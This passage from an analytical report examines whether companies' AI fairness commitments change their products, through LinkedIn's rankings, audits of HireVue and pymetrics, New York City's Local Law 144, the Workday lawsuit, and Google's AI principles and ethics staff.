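LinkedIn later added tools that leave the choice to recruiters. SHRM's *New LinkedIn Features Help Recruiters Improve DE&I Efforts* (2022) reported new features for building a more diverse candidate pool. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe "diversity nudges", which alert recruiters when women are underrepresented in a search and suggest broader criteria. Recruiters can also hide candidates' names and photographs.

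The 2023 framework also changed the default measure of fairness to predictive parity, which holds when people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of their group. If the software gives some candidates a 30% chance of answering a recruiter, 30% of the women and 30% of the men among them should answer.

By this standard, the problem LinkedIn fixed in 2018 might not count as bias. If women answer recruiters less often, an accurate model will rank them lower and still satisfy predictive parity. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that their measure can preserve the status quo and call this "a *conscious choice*". They leave efforts to make outcomes more equal to product design, and cite LinkedIn's representative rankings as "prior work" of that kind. LinkedIn was open about its measure and its reasons, which counts against a charge of fairness-washing. But a customer who remembers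 the 2018 promise could easily assume that "fair" still means the same thing.

LinkedIn has since extended its measurements to race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates probabilities from surname and location, much as Meta does. One team holds these estimates and another holds the scores. The teams combine the two in encrypted form, decrypt only the totals, and then delete the data on individuals. LinkedIn has used the method on two of its ranking systems. It needs such measurements to close any gaps, but measuring alone doesn't change how candidates are ranked.

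### An outside test in 2025

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first independent audit of the rankings, which they carried out without asking LinkedIn's permission. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 different searches from New York and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names. Two of them checked 5,700 profiles by hand and agreed with 95% of the labels.

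In the audit, the average skew of the worse-off gender was −0.360 in the first 25 places and −0.213 in the first 100, where LinkedIn had reported −0.011 in its 2018 test. If LinkedIn's figures use the same logarithm base as the audit's, −0.213 is close to the −0.259 from before the repair, which might suggest that the repair had stopped working. If they are in base ten, the audit's −0.213 becomes about −0.09, much better than before the repair. The measure also uses whichever gender is worse off in each search, so even random variation makes it negative.

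A fairer comparison is with the same candidates in random order. The table shows the average skew for each gender.

| | Women, first 25 | Men, first 25 | Women, first 100 | Men, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a job title | −0.25 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Searches for a specific vacancy | −0.14 | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Random order | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Women did worse in the first 25 places than they would have in a random order, and men did better. In the first 100, the differences were small. A working re-ranker should do much better than a random order, but these lists did not. Over the following days, women also dropped out of the first 25 about seven percentage points more often than men. The 2018 method doesn't address this problem because it balances each list separately.

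The auditors used Recruiter Lite, a version that costs $170 a month and hides members too distant from the user's contacts. LinkedIn may have balanced lists that included members the auditors couldn't see, and the full version may work differently. They never saw a diversity nudge, perhaps for the same reason. Their results for race showed no consistent pattern, and their race labels were much less reliable.

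Behzad and colleagues think that LinkedIn still applies some correction for gender, because the imbalance shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since a list of everyone who matches a search must reach the target share of women by its end. Six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people, so in those the imbalance had to disappear within 200 places. The imbalance also often jumped at the end of a page, which is better evidence because it suggests that the software adjusts something page by page.

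It is therefore unclear whether LinkedIn still uses the 2018 method, and its recruiting products keep changing. Hutchinson reports in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (2026) that LinkedIn launched Hiring Assistant 2 in September 2026, with more personalised candidate matching. LinkedIn could settle the question by publishing current figures or by giving auditors the access that Behzad and colleagues request, including test profiles that real recruiters can't see. In 2023 Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues wrote that LinkedIn would explore audits by outside experts it had vetted.

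## Hiring software: audits paid for by vendors and New York City's audit law

Before LinkedIn raised the idea of outside audits in 2023, two hiring-software vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, had paid outsiders to examine their products and had publicised the results. New York City had also passed a law requiring audits. An audit can be a credible signal because a vendor with a biased product risks exposure. But the risk is small if the vendor can choose what the auditor examines or which numbers go into the calculation.

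### The four-fifths guideline

US regulators use the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates, to look for unequal hiring. Suppose an employer selects 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice works against a protected group. This employer would have to select 24% of the women to reach 0.8. The guideline is a loose form of demographic parity, which would require 30%.

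A low ratio can also arise by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe the usual check, which compares the gap between two selection rates (s) with the gap that luck might produce:

z = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub>)]

Here n is the number of applicants in each group and p is the selection rate for both groups together. With 100 men and 100 women, z is 1.63, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. With 200 of each, z is 2.31, above the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

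Even a large and significant gap doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. It may prompt an investigation, in which the employer can argue that the practice serves a business need.

The guidelines apply to each job separately, which matters a lot when a vendor's software screens people for hundreds of jobs. In the invented example below, a vendor recommends applicants for two of those jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
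|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Driver | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 230 of 500 (46%) | 0.92 |

The vendor can truthfully report a ratio of 0.92, although the ratio for black applicants to analyst jobs is 0.60. Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. If one group applies mostly for jobs that few people get, the pooled ratio may be low even though both groups have the same selection rate for each job.

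### What HireVue announced and what its auditor examined

HireVue sells software that records video interviews and scores the answers. Critics had accused its algorithms of bias, and in 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The table compares HireVue's (2021) press release announcing the audit's outcome with ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020).

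| What HireVue announced | What ORCAA wrote |
|---|---|
| The assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | The same words, about ready-made assessments for early-career applicants |
| ORCAA audited "a representative use case" | The case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business |
| ORCAA had audited HireVue's algorithms | This was "not a comprehensive audit", and it left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients |

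HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, defended the announcement in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). She said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use, that most candidates take assessments that overlap with it, and that the press release had made the limited scope clear. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because there is more to learn from hard cases. Choosing a hard case is a sensible way to look for problems, but one case can't show how a company's other products perform.

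ORCAA's audit consisted mostly of interviews with HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA ranked the concerns they raised and reviewed HireVue's documents. It did not examine the code or the training data, though Zuloaga said the company had set no limits on access. ORCAA concluded that the assessments met the four-fifths guideline, but according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, it based this on HireVue's documentation and ran no analysis of its own. It also relied on HireVue's account of which fixes the company had made.

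The audit did lead to one fix. HireVue's software used to set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech to analyse. This happened more often to minority candidates, who gave more very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue now lets the algorithm score these answers, and minority candidates' videos are no longer sent to a person more often than others'. Candidates presumably care more about their scores, but ORCAA does not report whether the change raised or lowered them.

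HireVue's better-known change was to stop scoring people's facial movements. It announced this on the same day as the audit, but ORCAA's report shows that the company had begun phasing out the feature before the audit started.

Brookings concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms for bias, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral". The announcement comes close to fairness-washing, because HireVue took general credit based on a narrow review. But the audit did not show that the software was biased, and by agreeing to it HireVue took a risk that many companies avoid. O'Neil said she most often loses work because lawyers fear that an audit will find a problem the company can't fix and that the company will no longer be able to claim ignorance.

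### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics gave its auditors much more to examine. Applicants play a set of online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, the company trains a model to tell how 50 to 100 of the client's strong employees play from how other people play. Before releasing a model, it tests it on a separate group of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, who have reported their sex and race. If a group's impact ratio falls below 0.8, staff look for a different model, and if they can't find one that passes, they release none.

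In the summer of 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University checked whether pymetrics did this. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports their answers to five questions they had agreed on with the company beforehand.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
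| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying misleading data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Do safeguards catch errors or misconduct by staff? | Reasonably well. Staff complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a colleague reviews it, but no software blocks an untested model |
| Does the way staff prepare the data distort the test? | Some groups had more missing data, but this didn't change the result |

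pymetrics paid for the work. Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* set the price at $104,465, in three instalments that went to the university instead of to the researchers personally. The auditors delivered their findings only after the last payment, so the company couldn't make the money depend on a good result. It could read any publication 30 days early and have its repairs described there, but it could not edit the findings. The auditors also kept their tests secret from the company while they worked. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has published the contract, the budget and the auditors' report with one section redacted, along with his promise not to take a job with a competitor of pymetrics.

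The contract protected the auditors' findings better than their choice of what to examine. They had agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule and not to examine combined groups such as black women. They didn't test whether the games identify good workers, which Wilson told HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) he felt unqualified to judge. They also didn't examine the company's checks on models already in use. They assumed good faith from pymetrics, which itself drew the random sample of recent projects for them to inspect, though they later watched an employee build a model and confirmed that the process matched.

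Four of the published paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics. Wilson and colleagues state that these four helped with the background and discussion but did not alter the results, and that the university team alone wrote the original report. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) list pymetrics among the keywords of *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* and call on FAccT, which published the audit, to do more about conflicts of interest than have individuals disclose their funding.

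Brookings judged the audit much more thorough than HireVue's, but regretted that the auditors had not published bias figures for the finished models. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents it as an example of accountable AI "done well". The audit is good evidence that pymetrics followed its stated procedure in 2020, but it doesn't show how job applicants fared, because the auditors did not study them.

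### What happened to pymetrics' applicants

Bommasani and colleagues did look at them, using records that pymetrics provided of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics barred the company from editing or vetoing the research.

| | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on this group |
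|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The pooled ratios all passed comfortably, as they had in the company's own earlier analysis. But when positions were tested individually, about 82 of the 772 with enough data showed adverse impact on black applicants, after correcting for the hundreds of tests run at once. Without that correction, the figure would be 136. The affected positions received a quarter of all applications from black people. If the models had recommended black applicants for these jobs as often as they recommended the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications would have got through.

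This is consistent with the 2020 audit, because pymetrics tested each model on a balanced group of past players, and the people who later applied for a particular job could be quite different. Wilson and colleagues had warned of this. They were partly reassured because pymetrics said it rechecked models in use and replaced those that failed, but they hadn't audited that step. The rechecks may have missed many failures, or the company may have replaced the models only after thousands of people had applied.

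The study is limited because about 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They also found a problem that impact ratios don't measure. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days, so someone whose results suit few of its models can fail repeatedly, whatever their race or sex.

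In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it "proactively" debiases each algorithm to make sure it complies with the federal rules. The models for about one position in ten fell short of that promise, but the programme was not entirely empty.

Nobody knows how large the gaps would have been without the testing. Pymetrics also handed over the data that exposed them, which an insincere company would be unlikely to do. Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

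### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law binds employers and employment agencies, not vendors. According to the city's summary, quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers and agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

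The published summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave the combinations out of their audit. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

New York City's rules exclude auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial stake in its maker, but allow auditors to charge for the audit. The audits are therefore not strictly independent. Brookings points out that an auditing firm depends on such fees to survive.

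Pooling is a problem here too. A vendor may collect data from many employers and give it to one auditor, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the jobs and employers. The media company Paramount, for instance, hosts BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) on its website, which reports an audit of the pymetrics platform. An applicant may not be able to learn from such a document how the software treats people like her in one job at one company.

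For tools that produce scores, the rules require the auditor to count how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% may have a much lower ratio between groups' selection rates at its real cut-off. Wilson and colleagues saw that the choice of cut-off can matter. The pymetrics model they studied most closely passed the four-fifths test at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, but they did not report that it passed at every stricter cut-off.

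Auditors have also complained about the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an audit firm, list data quality and the choice of groups among the law's difficulties. Gerchick et al. (2025) note that even some people who have carried out these audits argue that the audits do not evaluate a hiring tool as a whole.

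### Why a missing notice proves little

The employer decides whether the law covers its software. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

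For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices.

An employer without a notice might be breaking the law, might not use automated hiring software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and because of it their figures can't provide a rate of violations.

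Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair. An employer with a bad result has good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the public mostly sees the audits that went well.

The city has more power to investigate than students do, but it found little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. Among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's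 auditors found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller found that the department had particular trouble detecting non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements, and DLA Piper advised employers to expect stricter enforcement. The law was still in force in mid-2026, when Bommasani and colleagues recommended that auditors measure each position separately. Neither the Comptroller nor Wright and colleagues measured whether the law had made hiring fairer, so its effect on applicants remains unknown.

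### Mobley v. Workday

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can obtain data that a vendor would never publish. Workday, which sells personnel software to large employers, lists fairness among its AI principles and has said that its tools consider qualifications and not traits such as race, age or disability. The LinkedIn case showed that software can favour one group without using such traits.

Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. He claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

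The federal court in California has so far ruled on who may sue and over what, but not on whether Workday's software is biased. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. Her ruling mattered to the whole industry because vendors had generally assumed that only their customers could be liable. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

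In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims, including disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" for a company based in California, since the argument seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead.

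Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, calls the ruling a warning to employers, but the judge has not found against Workday. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Mobley's rejections alone don't prove bias, because one person's record can't show how the software treats a group. To show that, the plaintiffs need selection rates for older and younger applicants, preferably for each job. An audit under Local Law 144 would not supply those rates because it doesn't cover age.

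## Fairness staff inside companies: Google and the interview studies

Auditors and plaintiffs mostly examine hiring software after it has screened people, but many technology companies employ researchers and engineers to find unfairness before a product launches. A company's fairness commitment is more believable if these employees can change or stop a product, though the company can point to them when critics complain even if they can't.

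Google has tried measures including published principles, an outside council, a research team and launch reviews. Outsiders know more than usual about how these worked because Google's disputes with its staff became public.

### Principles, training and a nine-day council

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. One of the seven objectives was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", especially bias related to traits such as race, gender, income and ability. Google also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

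The next day, The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) called the principles "broad (and useless)". The critic had a point about fairness, because Google promised only to "seek to avoid unjust impacts" and named no way to measure them, so it would be hard to show that a product had broken the promise. The list of excluded applications was more specific, and Google cited its principles when it withdrew from the Pentagon competition later that year.

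According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), more than 10,000 employees took training on unfair bias in machine learning, though attendance figures don't show whether anyone built a fairer product afterwards.

In March 2019 Google also announced a council of eight outside experts. Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider hard questions such as "facial recognition and fairness in machine learning", and he planned four meetings for that year. Employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

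Critics often cite the council as an example of ethics washing. Its members were unpaid and Google was free to ignore their advice, so it might have had little influence even if it had survived. But employees forced Google to back down within days, which took more power than the council would have had, so the way the council ended doesn't suggest that the company could ignore ethical objections.

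### The dispute over a research paper

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, later joined Google and led its Ethical AI research team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They warned that these models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudice from collections of web text too large for anyone to check. They also warned that readers may mistake fluent text for understanding.

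Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and said that if Google refused her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The two sides dispute most of the other details.

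| | Google's account | The critics' account |
|---|---|---|
| How Gebru left | She resigned when Google did not meet her conditions | Google fired her before she had resigned |
| Why Google objected to the paper | It ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased | It criticised a technology important to Google's business |
| How Google reviewed the paper | The authors gave reviewers one day instead of two weeks | Reviewers often approved papers at short notice and normally looked only for confidential information |
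| Why Google dismissed Mitchell | She copied confidential files out of the company | She was looking for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru |

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls both departures dismissals, which in Gebru's case adopts the critics' side of the argument.

The paper may have left out relevant research, as Google said, but authors usually fix that by adding references, so the omission doesn't explain why the managers wanted the paper withdrawn. Google's chief executive apologised for how the affair had shaken employees' trust, but did not reverse the decision. The paper came out in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, which then suspended Google's sponsorship.

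The dispute is good evidence that Google's fairness researchers were not free to criticise an important technology under the company's name. It is weaker evidence about the technology itself, because the team's job was research, and a company can silence a researcher and still fix the product she criticised.

### Fairness work that reached Google's products

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* lists "product impact" among the areas where the company had advanced. Some of the changes are easy to identify, such as one to Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", and Translate used to turn "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor". From December 2018 it offered both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

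In 2020 Google stopped its Cloud Vision service from labelling people in photographs as men or women, citing its principle on bias. Microsoft announced that it would retire a similar feature two years later. Reuters also reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had declined to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, because the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias.

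This work continued after Gebru and Mitchell left. In 2022 Google released a ten-shade scale of skin tones that it had developed with the sociologist Ellis Monk. The scale is finer than the one used in *Gender Shades*, and Google began using it that year to check and improve its image products. According to Google's *AI Principles 2022 Progress Update* (2022), doing such work early has a practical benefit, because repairing a product after launch wastes engineers' time.

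Fairness work can also go wrong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of black and Asian people when asked for German soldiers of the Second World War. Google paused the generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the software to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. Google had changed the product to make it fairer but had not tested the change well enough.

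Gebru and Mitchell also helped invent the model card, a short document about an AI model that is supposed to include the model's results for different groups of people. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company still publishes model cards, with "essential information regarding model creation, function, and intended use". That description doesn't mention results by group, so Google may have kept the practice but dropped the part that dealt with fairness.

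Google's commitment therefore changed some things, but Google decided which changes to announce, and they affect a small part of what it makes. Nobody outside the company has measured its products before and after it adopted the principles, the way researchers measured facial analysis software.

### The revision of 2025

Google replaced its AI principles in February 2025, the same week it told employees it was dropping its diversity hiring targets. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had removed the section on weapons and surveillance. Google's *AI Principles* now reduce the 2018 objective on bias to the phrase "avoid unfair bias", at the end of a point about testing and safeguards, and omit the list of traits such as race and gender.

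Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the revision, gives several reasons for it. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. Google also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI. The company still promised to respect international law and human rights and to proceed only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

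Common frameworks might explain why Google shortened its general objectives, but not why it stopped ruling out particular uses, since a company can follow a shared standard and also refuse to build weapons. The rivalry with other countries is a better explanation for that change.

The revision made Google's vague promise about fairness vaguer, but its products did not necessarily become less fair. A company that claims less credit for fairness also has less opportunity for fairness-washing. The revision does show that voluntary principles offer little protection, because Google could withdraw in a blog post what it had called concrete standards seven years earlier.

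### What fairness staff told Stanford researchers

Google's troubles might be specific to Google. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines such work at other companies through interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without that focus. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Of the four researchers who ran the study, one worked at Google and the others were at Stanford.

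Engineers and product managers were rarely openly hostile to the interviewees and usually said they wanted to help. Problems began when helping took time or money.

Executives set launch dates, and product managers decided how to spend the time and budget until then. Fairness staff had neither a budget for collecting better data nor the authority to delay a launch. Product teams often consulted them only after training the model, when a serious repair would have meant missing the launch date. A former employee of a large company, whom the researchers call Sam, remembered being told, "We don't have time for this." Interviewees reported better experiences when teams asked for their advice during product design.

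*Demands for numerical proof.* Companies judged teams by a few key metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. Anyone who wanted to slow down a product for ethical reasons had to show that not doing so would cost the company more money. An intern called James, whose job was to find such proof, never saw any that was good enough. Engineers also asked whether a score of 80% or 85% counted as fair, and often there was no accepted answer. Some feared that making their models fairer would make them less accurate, but an interviewee called Dave said this rarely happened, which agrees with LinkedIn's results.

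Companies frequently reorganised their teams. Fairness staff relied on personal contacts because they couldn't give orders, so every reorganisation destroyed some of their influence. James had three bosses in three months. Without anyone who remembered the team's earlier work, he had trouble avoiding projects that colleagues had already tried.

Some interviewees found ways around these obstacles. One, called Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. Another, called Dave, found out who had the most influence in a team and made sure they were in the room when he presented his results. These tactics sometimes worked, but whether a product became fairer then depended on who happened to be working on it.

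Speaking up could also damage a career. Dave left one company because he expected that he would have to stop a bad launch and would have no protection if he did. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru as an example of the danger, especially for people from marginalised groups. Google's dispute with her may therefore have discouraged criticism at other companies.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is, but a team can hardly influence products whose managers don't know it exists.

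Most of the more than 150 people the researchers approached did not take part, many citing confidentiality agreements. The people treated worst may be the ones whose agreements forbid them to talk, and contented staff may see no reason to, so the sample could make companies look better or worse than they are.

Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a summary for policymakers, concludes that relatively few companies have "institutionalized meaningful change". It draws on interviews with 25 people, which can't establish how many companies have changed. The interviews are much more useful for understanding how a company can employ capable fairness staff and still launch a product that those staff would have changed.

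### What moves companies to act

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had persuaded companies to take responsible AI more seriously. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in 2023, and all 16 named fear of bad press. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to show their managers. Good press hardly mattered, except at one organisation that wanted to live up to an ethics award.

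One participant's company was working on responsible AI but kept quiet about it because it feared that journalists would find fault with whatever it announced. This fits poorly with the simplest account of fairness-washing, in which companies do the work to be praised for it. If the work changed its products, the company belongs under "change without credit" in the table in the first section. The same fear can also discourage useful work. The company avoided any measure that would have made its efforts visible, and some of those measures might have helped users.

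The interviewees disagreed about how generative AI had affected them. Most said it had made people more aware of the harm AI can do. One added that it had increased the desire to launch new products by even more, and that fairness staff had therefore not gained power on balance.

### A review of 161 studies

In August 2026, Deng, Balayn and colleagues published a much broader survey, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They read 161 studies from between 2019 and August 2025 of people who build AI in companies, and found that fairness work had become more common and better organised.

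| Task | Studies published up to 2022 | Studies published from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for unfairness | Many developers did none, and others found bias by chance or after a public complaint | More companies had set procedures, and some teams began while still defining the problem |
| Making decisions explainable | Staff improvised their own methods | Some companies set explicit goals and ran internal audits |
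| Documentation | Patchy, and mostly the work of motivated individuals | Designated staff often did it, and for some it counted towards their performance targets |

The last row suggests that companies can solve one of the problems Ali and colleagues described. Staff whose own targets include documentation no longer have to choose between doing it and getting promoted.

The review also found that staff often still lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations, and that general-purpose fairness tools didn't suit particular products well. Companies in finance, healthcare and personnel, where discrimination law already applies, often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it, which is a clear case of decoupling. Deng and colleagues also count Bughin's survey as evidence of growing awareness, although it found that extensive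 practice was rare.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They therefore have some stake in reporting progress, though they also describe the remaining gaps at length.

Their sources are a bigger limitation. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three used observation of staff at work, and two used controlled experiments. Interviews record what staff report but don't measure what the software does. An engineer may sincerely describe thorough testing of a model that still rejects more women than men.

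The trend may also partly reflect who was interviewed rather than a real change. Researchers look for people who do this work, and companies have created more specialised jobs since 2019, so later studies may have reached more specialists. One study in the review largely avoids this problem because it interviewed the same 26 people in both 2020 and 2023. They also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics more seriously, though this is still evidence about attitudes, not products.

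### Companies that closed their ethics teams

The studies found that companies' fairness routines were becoming more professional, but over the same period several companies broke up the teams responsible for them. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team investigated complaints about how the site cropped photographs. In 2021 it reported that the cropping departed from demographic parity by 8% in favour of women and 4% in favour of white people. Twitter largely stopped cropping automatically and let users preview how a photograph would appear. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed most of the team.

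Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI. In early 2024 Google broke up the team that had checked projects against its AI principles. The company moved much of the team's work to another department and said the work would continue.

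A company can close its fairness team without giving up on fairness. Specialists may achieve more inside product teams, where they can give advice early. But they then report to managers whose main concern is the launch, and they lose colleagues who would support them in a dispute. A team's earlier work can also still count after a closure, as at Twitter, which changed its cropping software before it dismissed the people who had studied it.

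### Sincere staff and competitive pressure

Frimpong offers an explanation for such cases that doesn't require anyone in the company to act in bad faith. He uses the term "ethics suppression" for when a company has real ethical oversight, but it loses influence over decisions as competition increases. Shorter deadlines leave reviewers less time, and several departments share responsibility, but none of them can stop a launch.

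Such a company is still fairness-washing by the definition in the first section if it keeps taking credit for oversight that no longer affects its products. Frimpong's explanation is an alternative only to the idea that companies deliberately deceive the public. The two explanations call for different remedies, because exposing a deception won't help staff who have too little time. Frimpong also expects the influence of ethics staff to rise and fall with competition.

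| | Ethics suppression | Deliberate fairness-washing |
|---|---|---|
| When fairness staff are weakest | When rivals are launching products quickly | At all times, because the company never meant them to have influence |
| Which work gets done | Quick and early repairs, including some that outsiders never hear about | Mostly work that the company can publicise |
| Effect of a law that binds all rivals | The company can afford to give staff more time | The company looks for a cheap way to appear compliant |

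The interviews fit suppression better on the second point. Kate presented her repairs as ordinary product improvements, and they brought her employer no credit for fairness. The work that Wang and colleagues' participant described brought no such credit either. Ali and colleagues also reject ethics washing as an "overly simplistic interpretation" of what they found, because their interviewees sometimes changed products.

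Lack of time explains Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell less well. Google parted with them almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the race in generative AI. Language models were already a competitive field in 2020, but Google was not yet rushing to catch up. A wish to protect an important technology from criticism explains the dispute at least as well as a lack of time does.

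A further difficulty is that Bughin's survey linked pressure from rivals with *more* responsible practice. A race to launch a new kind of product may have the opposite effect, but if so, the term "competitive pressure" is too broad to help much in predicting how companies will behave.

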